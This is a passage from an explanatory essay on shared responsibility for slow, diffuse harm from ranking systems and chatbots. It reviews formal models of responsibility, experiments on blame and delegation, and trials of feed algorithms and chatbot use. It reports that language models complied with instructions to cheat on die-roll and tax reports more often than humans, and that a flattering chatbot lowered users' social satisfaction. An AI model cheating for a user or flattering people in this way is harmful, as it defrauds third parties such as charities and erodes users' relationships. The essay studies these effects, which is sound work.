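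The equivalence fails with three options. Suppose one person can either choose option 1 or let a colleague choose between options 2 and 3. She could have avoided any of the three results, so there is no gap, but neither person can ever choose among all three.

The definition of responsibility also needs adjusting when people lack information. If Bob draws the shorter of two straws without knowing which is which, he could have avoided it by picking the other, but he didn't know that. Naumov and Tao therefore hold a person responsible only if that person knew which action would have prevented the outcome. Under this condition, the class of procedures without responsibility gaps is strictly larger than a narrow version of elected dictatorship and strictly smaller than a broad one.

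*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025), a companion paper, proves that any procedure without diffusion is also an elected dictatorship. If only two people take part, one of them must be able to guarantee any result from the start. Both findings apply to procedures in which people act one at a time, knowing all earlier moves, and chance plays no role. There can be more than two options.

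The converse is false, because an elected dictatorship can still leave responsibility diffuse. In a simplified model of American law-making, Congress can pass a bill, the president can veto it, and Congress can override the veto. Congress can therefore guarantee either result, which makes the model an elected dictatorship. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress does not override the veto, either could have made the bill law, so responsibility is diffuse and each can blame the other.

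These results make accountability look very demanding, partly because someone must be responsible for every outcome. Jiang and Naumov count only harmful outcomes. By that standard, the river example has no responsibility gap, even though the fish die only if both factories pollute. Jiang and Naumov's model assumes that each person acts once, in a fixed order, and sees all earlier choices.

Checking a procedure for responsibility gaps or diffusion is hard. A procedure has no gaps only if, in every sequence of choices that ends in harm, someone could have made a different choice that would have prevented the harm whatever others chose later. Checking every possibility soon becomes impractical, since twenty teams making one yes-or-no choice each can produce more than a million combinations. When a compact logical formula describes the procedure, no efficient general method of checking for gaps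 exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The same is true of checking for diffusion, although that belongs to an easier class of problems. Surprisingly, checking that a procedure avoids both gaps and diffusion also belongs to this easier class.

Their proof also shows that, in such a procedure, once it is the turn of somebody who can guarantee safety, that person's choice must settle the outcome, whatever anyone does afterwards. So, under these assumptions, a company that wants exactly one person to be responsible whenever harm occurs has to give one person a decisive choice, which a slow trolley problem seems to lack.

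### Making several people responsible on purpose

Mohsen and Naumov treat diffusion as something to aim for. They say a procedure has "peer k-oversight" if every harmful result has at least k agents who are responsible for it in the guaranteeing sense. With k = 1, this means there are no gaps. With k = 2, it requires what the 2025 papers call diffusion, so that each agent provides a backup if the other makes a mistake or goes rogue. They intend it for groups of AI agents that check one another.

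Some formal analyses of shared responsibility keep the possible choices and results fixed and change only who controls each choice. For example, suppose three factories stand around three lakes, and each must dump waste in one of its two neighbouring lakes. Fish die if two factories use the same lake. If the factories are independent and act in turn, there can be a responsibility gap, in which fish die although no single factory could have guaranteed their survival. Giving one company control of the last two factories closes the gap, because that company can always save the fish. Giving one company the first two does not, because the third factory can still choose a lake that is already in use.

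Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves k-oversight, some division among just k agents also achieves it. They give an efficient method that either finds such a division or shows that none exists. The agents must act one at a time and know the current state of the process, which may return to earlier states. The method needs a full map of the possible states, and that map can be enormous.

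In the four-feed example, there is a responsibility gap when each feed has a separate owner. If one owner bought two feeds, it could withdraw both and leave users with 20 inferences a day, so it would be responsible for any illness. If two owners had two feeds each, both would be responsible. However, users would then depend on two large companies instead of four smaller ones. Each owner might also wait for the other to withdraw, which the theorem does not rule out because it guarantees only that k agents can prevent the harm.

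### Counterfactual harm

Measures of responsibility take the harm as given. In 2022, Jonathan Richens and his co-authors proposed a measure of the harm itself, called counterfactual harm. It compares each person's outcome with the outcome that person would have had under some default action, such as no treatment. The difference counts as harm if the default would have been better, and otherwise the harm is zero, so one person's benefit can't cancel another person's loss.

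Suppose doctors can give a drug in a low or a high dose. These figures are invented.

| Per 100 patients | No treatment | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Recover only because of the drug | – | 30 | 40 |
| Would have recovered without the drug, but don't | – | 0 | 10 |

Both doses lead to 80 recoveries, so a doctor who looks only at the average result would be indifferent between them. If a lost recovery counts as one unit, the counterfactual harm is 0 for the low dose and 0.1 per patient for the high dose. A doctor who gives extra weight to not making patients worse would choose the low dose.

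The same distinction applies to the feed. An excess of 365 cases might mean that it made 365 people ill and protected nobody, or that it made 565 ill and protected 200 others. The counterfactual harm would be 365 in the first case and 565 in the second. An ordinary trial can't tell these cases apart, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the feed. The amount of harm may also differ depending on whether the default is a feed of calm posts or no feed at all.

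### Adding harm over people

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern have shown that measuring the harm to a whole population by adding up each person's expected harm can give counterintuitive or inappropriate answers.

The ranking example suggests why. Suppose each of the 365 illnesses takes away ten years of good health, for a yearly total of about 1.33 million days. Giving each of the million users a bad headache lasting a day and a third would produce the same total, but many people would still think the illnesses were worse. The sum also ignores who bears the risk. It would be the same whether all 365 cases were certain to fall on one small group of vulnerable users or everyone shared the risk equally.

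One could give greater weight to large losses, or ignore very small ones. Ignoring small losses is dangerous when harm accumulates. Before anyone falls ill, each user's expected loss is about 1.33 days a year, so a rule that ignored losses under two days would put the harm to the whole population at zero. Giving extra weight to large losses avoids this only if the weights are applied to the losses from the illnesses that will result, rather than to each user's expected loss.

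### Causation without blame

All these figures depend on a causal model, a description of what affects what. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, repeats that the degree of responsibility assumes all the relevant facts and the way the world works are known. For a real feed, nobody knows the limit at which a user falls ill. If it were 3,600 exposures instead of 3,000, each exposure's degree of responsibility would be 1/51 instead of 1/651, and if it were 3,649, the degree would be 1/2.

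The degree of responsibility can depend on the choice of model, even when people agree on what happened. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. A simple model includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, and gives Suzy a degree of 1/2. A more detailed model also includes whose rock hit, and gives her a degree of 1, unless one rules out the unrealistic possibility that Billy's accurate throw would have missed. Probabilities can represent uncertainty about which model is right, but someone still has to choose those probabilities.

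Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave a person's intentions and alternatives out of their measure, so even a correct model would not settle who deserves blame. A child who plays with a gun and kills his father has degree of responsibility 1, though he probably had no idea what would happen. Chockler and Halpern say that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision morally would also require considering what else he could have done. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure.

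The degree of responsibility also doesn't determine how much anyone owes. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle together and either alone would have broken it, each has degree 1/2. Under a standard principle of American accident law, the owner can still recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. The four feed companies also have degree 1/2 each, because each would become pivotal if one other company withdrew. A court that applied the same principle could make one company pay for every illness.

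## Experiments on how people act and blame when responsibility is spread

A formal measure can give four feed companies equal degrees of responsibility, but it can't predict whether any would withdraw its feed, or whom the public would blame if none did. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on how people act when they share responsibility and how they assign blame. Most involve one choice and an obvious victim, so they are only indirect evidence about slow harm. They also can't establish whom people *ought* to blame.

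### Bystanders in an emergency

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let participants overhear what seemed to be another participant having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent tried to help, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who thought four others were.

Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that people feel less responsible when somebody else could act instead. (Naumov's formal use of the term doesn't depend on what anyone feels.) Later studies found a similar pattern in real emergencies, such as in whether witnesses called an ambulance for an overdose. In one study, the effect disappeared when the other bystander seemed unable to help.

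The victim isn't necessarily worse off in a crowd. If five listeners each had an independent 31 per cent chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help would be 84 per cent, almost the same as for a listener who is alone. Real bystanders influence one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Having more people involved would help less at the ranking company. One person can call an ambulance, but stopping the feed required the product manager to pass on the analyst's finding and the executive to act on it. If each had a 62 per cent chance of doing their part, the chance of success would be only 38 per cent. There is also no equivalent of a cry for help to alert the staff.

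### Money or the life of a mouse

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied people who could cause a harm, rather than bystanders who fail to prevent one. They showed 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a video of mice being gassed. Of these, 124 chose alone between €10 and the life of one healthy mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight about eight mice. Each could take €10 whatever the others did, but if even one person in a group took the money, all eight mice died. Group members chose at the same time, without knowing what the others would do.

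Among participants who decided alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups. Every group lost its mice. The difference is statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.04).

The deaths of all the mice in the groups are weaker evidence than they seem that being in a group changes people's choices. One person's choice was enough to kill all of a group's mice, so even if people in groups had chosen exactly as people did alone, a group of eight would have spared its mice less than 1 per cent of the time.

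Falk and colleagues also asked group members how likely it was that the other seven would all spare the mice, because their own choice would decide the outcome only if they did. People who thought this less likely took the money more often. Half of the group members put the chance at 10 per cent or lower. Judging by how people actually chose, the chance was about 0.2 per cent.

Kagan's expected-harm argument would partly excuse the group members who took the money. Someone who refuses €10 alone saves one mouse. A group member who sees a 10 per cent chance of being pivotal can expect to save 0.8 of a mouse by refusing, but only about a sixtieth of a mouse at the true chance. So many people may have taken the money because refusing would have achieved less, rather than because the group had weakened their consciences. Still, 17.9 per cent of those who were certain they couldn't make a difference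 refused the money.

The comparison may understate the effect, because group members were risking eight mice instead of one. Using a model of how people weigh money against the mice, Falk and colleagues estimate that only about 9 per cent would have taken the money if they had decided alone about all eight.

The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died without the experiment, although participants learned this only afterwards. Falk and colleagues repeated the test with 481 people and no animals. Participants could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, one person keeping the money cancelled the whole group's €120 donation. In some groups everyone chose at the same time, and in others people chose in turn and could see earlier choices. Everyone in the groups, and most people who decided alone, then unexpectedly had to choose again.

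| Setting | Kept the money, first round | Kept the money, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.7% | About 40% |
| Groups, choosing together | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Groups, choosing in turn | 72.1% | 86.3% |

Repetition made almost no difference to people who decided alone, but people in groups became more selfish after learning that somebody had destroyed the first donation. When people chose in turn, about 95 per cent of those who knew the donation was already lost kept the money. Among those who chose first, 43.3 per cent kept the money in the first round, much like people deciding alone, but 76.7 per cent kept it in the second.

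Self-deception probably wasn't the main reason participants believed their choice didn't matter. Falk and colleagues asked 87 observers, who had no money at stake and so no motive to deceive themselves, to estimate the chance that a participant's choice would matter. Their estimates were similar to the participants'.

### Telling a machine to cheat

The groups in Bonn shared responsibility with other people, whereas *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people let software act for them. The researchers asked 597 Americans to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so reporting ten sixes would earn 60 cents, 25 cents more than an honest report.

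Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and 95 per cent were honest. The others had to delegate the reports to a machine in one of three ways. Those who wrote explicit rules, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6", were honest about 75 per cent of the time. Others chose a set of example reports to train the machine, and about half chose the honest examples. The last group set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

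A second experiment with 801 people made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating more comfortable, because people can profit from a lie without spelling it out.

The dial result needs some care because anyone who chose one of the five middle positions counted as a partial cheat. A person who set the dial at random would have had a one in seven chance (about 14 per cent) of counting as honest, which is close to the observed figure. Changing the labels on the dial made no difference to the result, and the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, but random settings would have raised those numbers too. The fall from 95 to 75 per cent with explicit rules doesn't have this problem, though the researchers hadn't predicted it.

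Setting the ranking system to maximise minutes spent resembles turning the dial towards profit. But participants who turned the dial that way knew the machine could earn more only by misreporting the rolls. The product manager did not know anything comparable when she chose the objective, so the experiment is better evidence about managers who suspect what their system will do and prefer not to ask.

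In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. The experiment found no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than humans. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79 per cent of the time. People did so only about 40 per cent of the time, although they were paid to follow instructions. These models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

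In a fourth experiment, participants had to declare their earnings for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross, so cheating deprived the charity of money. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income, compared with 85.0 per cent for a human agent. Human agents fully obeyed 26 per cent of the requests to declare nothing, while machines fully obeyed 61 per cent. Delegating to a machine can therefore remove a person who might have refused.

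Köbis and colleagues also let people choose an agent based on its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A company that keeps the winner of an A/B test makes a similar choice, though it may not see how that version got its results.

The researchers asked participants about guilt and responsibility, but the answers had no clear interpretation, so the results do not show that people who delegate *feel* less responsible.

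In the Harvard Gazette's *Facebook's moral quandary*, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene explains the behaviour of Facebook's executives by how different ways of causing harm feel. He imagines a trolley heading for someone's antique guitar. Pushing a stranger onto the track to save the guitar would feel like murder. Diverting the trolley towards a stranger would feel slightly easier to defend, and leaving a switch that already pointed at the stranger would feel easier still. Greene thinks the executives were in the last position, because any harm was an indirect side effect of running their business. He did not test this interpretation on executives.

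### How intentions and results affect blame

The experiments on blame mostly use short written stories. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) varied three facts in each story: whether a person wanted to cause harm, whether they believed they would, and whether harm occurred. In one story, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. She may or may not want to burn his hand, and may or may not expect the heat to reach it. He either gets burned or lets go in time.

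Cushman collected answers online from 1,120 people in his first three experiments, 160 for each type of question. Each person read eight stories and rated only one thing, such as how wrong the behaviour was or how much blame the person deserved. The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each fact explained in the first two experiments. The rest came from combinations of facts and from error.

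| Judgement | Belief | Desire | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

An act's outcome hardly affected how wrong participants thought the act was, but it substantially affected how much blame and punishment they assigned. They even gave a little blame to people who neither wanted nor expected any harm. What the person believed mattered most for every judgement. This would count against the product manager after she heard from the analyst, and in favour of an executive who had never asked.

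In Cushman's third experiment, when Jenny tried to burn her partner and failed, he picked up a different piece of hot metal and burned himself. People blamed Jenny less in this case than when her attempt failed and nobody was hurt. Cushman suggests that an injury makes people look for its cause, and that they are more lenient once they find that the cause was something else.

The wording of the question may explain part of this. If nobody is hurt, people asked how much blame Jenny deserves may think the question is about her attempt. If her partner is burned, they may think it is about the burn, which she didn't cause.

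Either explanation could matter for slow harm, which usually has another possible cause. In the ranking example, most of the patients would have fallen ill anyway. Someone who hears about one patient may reasonably conclude that the feed probably didn't cause the illness, and so judge the company more leniently. This is a guess, because Cushman didn't test uncertain causes or totals.

### Judging lucky and unlucky people together

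Most of Cushman's participants never saw two stories that differed only in the result. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) compares people who read one story from such a pair with people who read both. In one story, Anna leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone, and he drowns. In the other, Beth does the same and her son is unharmed.

In one experiment, 196 people read about either Anna or Beth. In another, 95 people read about both and rated each. The effect sizes below are the difference between Anna's and Beth's average ratings, divided by the typical spread of the ratings.

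| Judgement | Effect of the death, one story | Effect of the death, both stories | Rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

The effect on blame was therefore smaller when people could compare the cases, and came from a minority. A further 89 people had to say whether they agreed that the mothers deserved the same treatment. Again, 87 per cent thought the mothers equally blameworthy, but only 52 per cent thought they deserved equal punishment.

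In a larger experiment, 566 people each read one story. On average, they put the chance of an accident at 59 per cent if the child died in their story and 47 per cent if he didn't. Those who read that he died were also more inclined to think that Anna should have known the risk was high, though not that she did know. These results suggest that the effect arises because people reason backwards from a death to a greater risk, and from a greater risk to greater negligence.

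Nobes and colleagues (2023) likewise found that bad results increase blame mainly by making people seem more negligent. Results affected punishment more directly, and it was usually severe only when a person both seemed negligent and caused a bad result. This fits Kneer and Machery's finding that blame behaves more like wrongness than like punishment, whereas Cushman had grouped blame with punishment. In their review, *Mental states*, Kupfer and colleagues (2026) keep Cushman's grouping but accept that results can change what people infer about someone's state of mind.

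Kneer and Machery repeated the one-story experiment with 254 people, using a case much closer to the two careless teams discussed earlier. A toymaker buys paint from a supplier that has had problems with lead, and doesn't test it. Either three children die of lead poisoning or the paint turns out to be safe. As with the bath, people judged the toymaker more harshly when the children died.

In everyday life, people rarely see both cases. An investigator could reduce the effect of the result by looking at similar companies with no known victims, or by asking someone to judge the decision to skip the check before they learn what happened.

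### Blame for AI systems

None of these experiments measured how people divide blame among a developer, an operator, a user and a machine. Köbis and colleagues measured what people asked software to do, and the studies of blame used stories in which one person acted. These experiments hint at how people might judge the ranking company's staff, but they do not provide reliable percentages.

Since belief had the largest effect on blame in Cushman's first experiment, people would probably blame the product manager more than the engineer, who had never seen any health data. Kneer and Machery's results suggest that the executive would still get some blame, because people also care about what someone *should* have known. The effect of a machine in the story on blame for the humans is harder to guess. People might treat it as another cause and excuse the staff, or treat it as a tool and ignore it.

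Researchers testing this would also have to choose how to measure blame. If participants must divide 100 points among the parties, any points they give the machine leave fewer for the people, and they cannot express Floridi's view that everyone is fully responsible by default. Rating each party separately would let them blame the machine without excusing anyone.

### Whom people ought to blame

Survey answers can weaken an argument that relies on how people feel, though they can't prove that two people deserve equal blame. Moore's case for outcome luck, for example, relies on people's stronger resentment of those who cause harm. If that resentment comes partly from overestimating, after a death, how risky the act was, it is weaker evidence that those people deserve more blame. Kneer and Machery go further and claim that the puzzle of moral luck doesn't arise, since most people see no difference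 in blame once they compare the cases.

That claim is too strong. They asked how blameworthy Anna was "for leaving her son alone", not whether she was also to blame for his death. Someone who agrees with Zimmerman could give both mothers the same rating and still think Anna was to blame for more things. People who rate two stories one after the other may also give similar ratings to look consistent. A third of participants still wanted different punishments, which needs some justification if the mothers were equally at fault.

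An accident can be reasonable evidence that a risk was high, but not that anyone could have known this beforehand. A year of illness data may convince everyone that the feed is dangerous without proving that the executive should have realised it on the day of release.

The experiments on behaviour need the same caution. If most people would take €10 when their choice seems unlikely to matter, a manager who acts similarly is not unusually wicked. He may still be blameworthy, because the fact that most people would do the same doesn't excuse him.

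### From one choice to many small ones

No experiment described here tests harm that builds up over many small steps. In the second round of the charity experiment, each group started with a new donation, so nothing carried over from the first. The die-roll experiments come a little closer, because one instruction covered ten reports and the gains added up. But Köbis and colleagues never varied the number of rolls, so their results don't show whether people would choose differently if their instruction covered a million.

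An older experiment did involve gradual steps. As *The Psychology of Building Harmful Things* recounts, Stanley Milgram told participants in the early 1960s to give a man an electric shock whenever he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake, but participants believed they grew stronger as the session went on. Sixty-five per cent continued to what they believed was the maximum voltage. But everyone went through the same series, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have given the maximum shock if they had started with it. A scientist also told participants to continue, and the later shocks would not have been negligible if they had been real.

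The Bonn results probably apply to employees who know about a harm and think that refusing to take part would change nothing. They apply less well when each employee's actions add to the harm. In the experiments, the first selfish choice did all the damage, but on a feed each harmful change can make more people ill, so "it's happening anyway" is a worse excuse. It is not known whether employees would notice this difference, and each addition might seem so small that they would take even less care than the participants did.

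The studies of blame compare cases where someone dies with cases where no one does. After a year, two equally harmful feeds would no longer differ in this way, but people might react to the size of the total instead. Kupfer and colleagues report that people blame the same reckless act more harshly when it causes severe rather than minor harm. However, people may not respond to 365 unidentified cases in a table as they do to one drowned child.

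An experiment could test gradual harm directly. One group would choose once between keeping €10 and leaving €15 with a charity. Another would make 100 choices in a row, each between keeping 10 cents and leaving 15 cents with the charity. If more people in the second group took the full €10, small steps would have led some of them to do harm they would have refused to do all at once. Other participants could then rate how much they blame a person from each group who took the full €10, to test whether taking it in small steps reduces blame.

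## Measurements of small harms in deployed systems

Laboratory experiments can study an obvious harm, such as the death of a mouse. The effects of real feeds and chatbots may be tiny, and they are hard to separate from the many other things that change people's moods and opinions. The experiments described here lasted at most about six months and found small effects.

### Why slow harm is hard to detect

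Li and colleagues name three obstacles: salience, attribution and measurement.

Salient harms, which easily attract attention, are easier to report and fix. If a chatbot gives someone a dangerous instruction, anyone can copy the answer and send it to the company, which can reproduce the fault and assign a team to fix it. A slow loss of confidence in one's own judgement is harder to report because there is no particular answer to copy.

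It is hard to tell whether a system caused a harm, because people's beliefs, needs and relationships affect both how they use the system and what happens to them. The same problem arises with organisations. If a hospital's decisions get worse after it buys some software, the cause may be the software or a staffing change in the same month. Random assignment deals with much of this, because two large groups chosen by lot should be similar except in whether they got the system.

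To measure a slow harm, researchers have to choose an outcome, a length of time and something to compare it with, and they also need enough people. The invented ranking system raises a user's chance of illness within a year from 1 per cent to 1.0365 per cent. Suppose the company wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this rise, and accepts the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number of people it needs in each of two equal groups is roughly

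n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of illness and 7.85 follows from the chosen percentages. The answer is about 1.19 million people in each group, or 2.4 million in all. The feed has only a million users.

The number of people a study needs rises with the square of the precision required, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The table shows effects in standard deviations so that different outcomes can be compared. The first three rows use effect sizes from real studies.

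| Effect | Size in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| A flattering chatbot on satisfaction with social life | 0.20 | 390 |
| X's feed algorithm on political opinions | 0.12 | 1,090 |
| Altered feeds on hostility between parties | 0.027 | 21,500 |
| The invented feed on illness | 0.0036 | 1,190,000 |

A study big enough to detect any of the real effects could therefore miss the invented one. A study of a few thousand people that finds no effect on health can rule out a large effect, but not one that would make 365 people in a million ill.

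Researchers can manage with fewer people if they question the same people before and after a change, which removes much of the variation between individuals, or if they study the people most at risk. If all 365 extra illnesses fell on one identifiable tenth of the users, the rate in that tenth would rise from 1 per cent to 1.365 per cent, and a trial would need only about 14,000 people in each group. But the company would have to know beforehand which tenth to study. If it tested twenty unaffected groups after the event, it should expect one of them to look harmed by chance. Li and colleagues note that an average can hide a group that is being harmed, and that searching for such groups can produce unreliable findings.

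They argue that these difficulties are a reason to put more effort into detection, and aren't evidence that the risk is absent. That is right, but the difficulties aren't evidence that it is present either.

### What an engagement-based feed selects

Measuring what a feed shows people is much easier than measuring what it does to them. In February 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying or by lingering on them for two minutes. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the algorithm's top ten tweets for each of 806 American users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The participants rated all the tweets in random order.

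The figures below compare the algorithm's choices with the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see more tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's tweets also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and left readers feeling worse about their opponents (0.17). GPT-4's ratings of the tweets gave broadly similar results, so the findings about content don't depend only on readers' biases.

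The same data contain the best counterevidence. Readers also felt slightly happier after reading the algorithm's tweets, and overall they liked its selection slightly better than the newest tweets. For political tweets alone, it selected ones they said they wanted less.

The comparison probably misses part of the algorithm's influence, because over the years the algorithm may have affected whom users followed and what they wrote, which would also change the newest tweets. But a reader who thinks worse of the other party just after reading a tweet may no longer feel that way a few hours later. Milli and colleagues studied each timeline at one point in time, and they say it is unclear whether ranking algorithms have lasting effects on attitudes.

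### Whether feeds change political attitudes

The large experiments of 2020 suggested that social media feed algorithms don't change users' political attitudes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023) moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months during the American election campaign, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge, opinions on issues and affective polarisation (hostility towards people who support the other party) did not change significantly.

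*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) likewise found no effect on polarisation when users saw fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. These results are strong evidence against the idea that removing the algorithm would soon make people less hostile. They are weaker evidence that the algorithm never affected anyone, because the participants had already used it before the experiment began.

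*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) later tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The researchers recruited active American users of X in the summer of 2023. About a quarter of them already used the chronological feed, and the rest used the algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished.

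Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved people's opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, about 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political views. Neither switch affected hostility between the parties, party loyalty or well-being.

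The algorithm modestly raised the share of conservative posts, from 14.6 per cent in the chronological feed to 17.1 per cent. It cut the share of posts by news organisations much more, from 27 to 11 per cent. One extra conservative post is not a serious act of persuasion, but if a million similar users switched to the algorithmic feed and responded in the same way, about 55,000 more of them would object to the investigations.

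Whether this influence is harm depends on one's politics and on how much one minds the method. The result also comes from one platform in one summer, and from people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed. These people were older and better educated than the other participants. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found that only switching the algorithm on had an effect, but they accept that the two groups may have differed in personality.

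Two other experiments altered particular kinds of content instead of replacing the whole algorithm. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to rearrange volunteers' X feeds before the 2024 American election. A language model identified political posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. These posts made up about a tenth of what people saw. The extension moved them far down the feed in one experiment and added more in the other. In all, 1,256 people completed the ten-day study, in which feeds were altered for the last seven days.

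The participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both results only just reached statistical significance, and the true effects could plausibly be close to zero or twice as large. The effects were in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them, which makes the results somewhat more credible. About three-quarters of the participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, so users probably wouldn't reliably report an effect of this size.

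In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer version on Facebook, Reddit and X. They assigned 9,386 people to either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives, and followed them for up to six months around the same election. Some alternatives promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, one also demoted insults and outrage, and another added items from reliable news organisations.

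Together, the alternative feeds reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. The researchers had planned ten main outcomes, and only three showed significant effects. If the feeds had no effect, chance would still produce about one significant result in every two such studies. The finding on hostility is more believable than that suggests, because the estimates for all five feeds were in the same direction, but it remains uncertain.

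The alternative feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and people reported a slightly worse experience on the platforms. Adding news reduced hostility the most, but it also worsened the experience the most. These results give little support to the claim that ordinary feeds do serious harm, though some of the alternative feeds may not have been different enough to reveal it.

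### Chatbots and loneliness

A chatbot that talks to the same person every day seems more likely than a feed to affect that person's relationships. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week study of such effects in 981 people, who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

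People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. This result is the hardest to interpret because participants decided how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but they could not adjust for everything that happened afterwards. Somebody whose marriage broke up in the second week, for example, might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more.

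The trial's randomised comparisons are more reliable. The first version of the paper reported some differences between voice and text, and between personal and other topics. Li and colleagues describe an updated report that found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbots in general make people lonelier. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain this.

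The trial also provides little evidence about heavy use. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day on ChatGPT, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user spent 28. To find out whether long conversations cause loneliness, researchers would have to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to half an hour, which they might reasonably hesitate to do if they expected harm.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot, which agreed with users and supported their reasoning, with a neutral one that offered several points of view. In the longest of the five studies, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to the flattering chatbot, the neutral one, a third that challenged their opinions, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it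 every other day for three weeks.

At the end of the study, people who had used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who had used the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a person picked at random from the flattered group would be less satisfied than a person picked at random from the neutral group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. People in the flattered group were also closer to preferring the chatbot's advice to that of friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people and felt no less understood by them.

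Ibrahim and colleagues think the flattered group was comparing people with the chatbot. Participants given the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the flattered group. A smaller gap was associated with lower satisfaction. This explanation is plausible but less secure than the main result, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not how well understood people felt. They also tested a rival explanation, that flattery makes people think worse of whoever they have quarrelled with. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person more.

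The satisfaction result also needs some caution, because the researchers had listed the measure in advance only as exploratory, and three weeks is a short time in a friendship. If the result holds up, it is a good example of an effect that nobody would find by reading the chatbot's kind replies.

### Effects on people outside the trial

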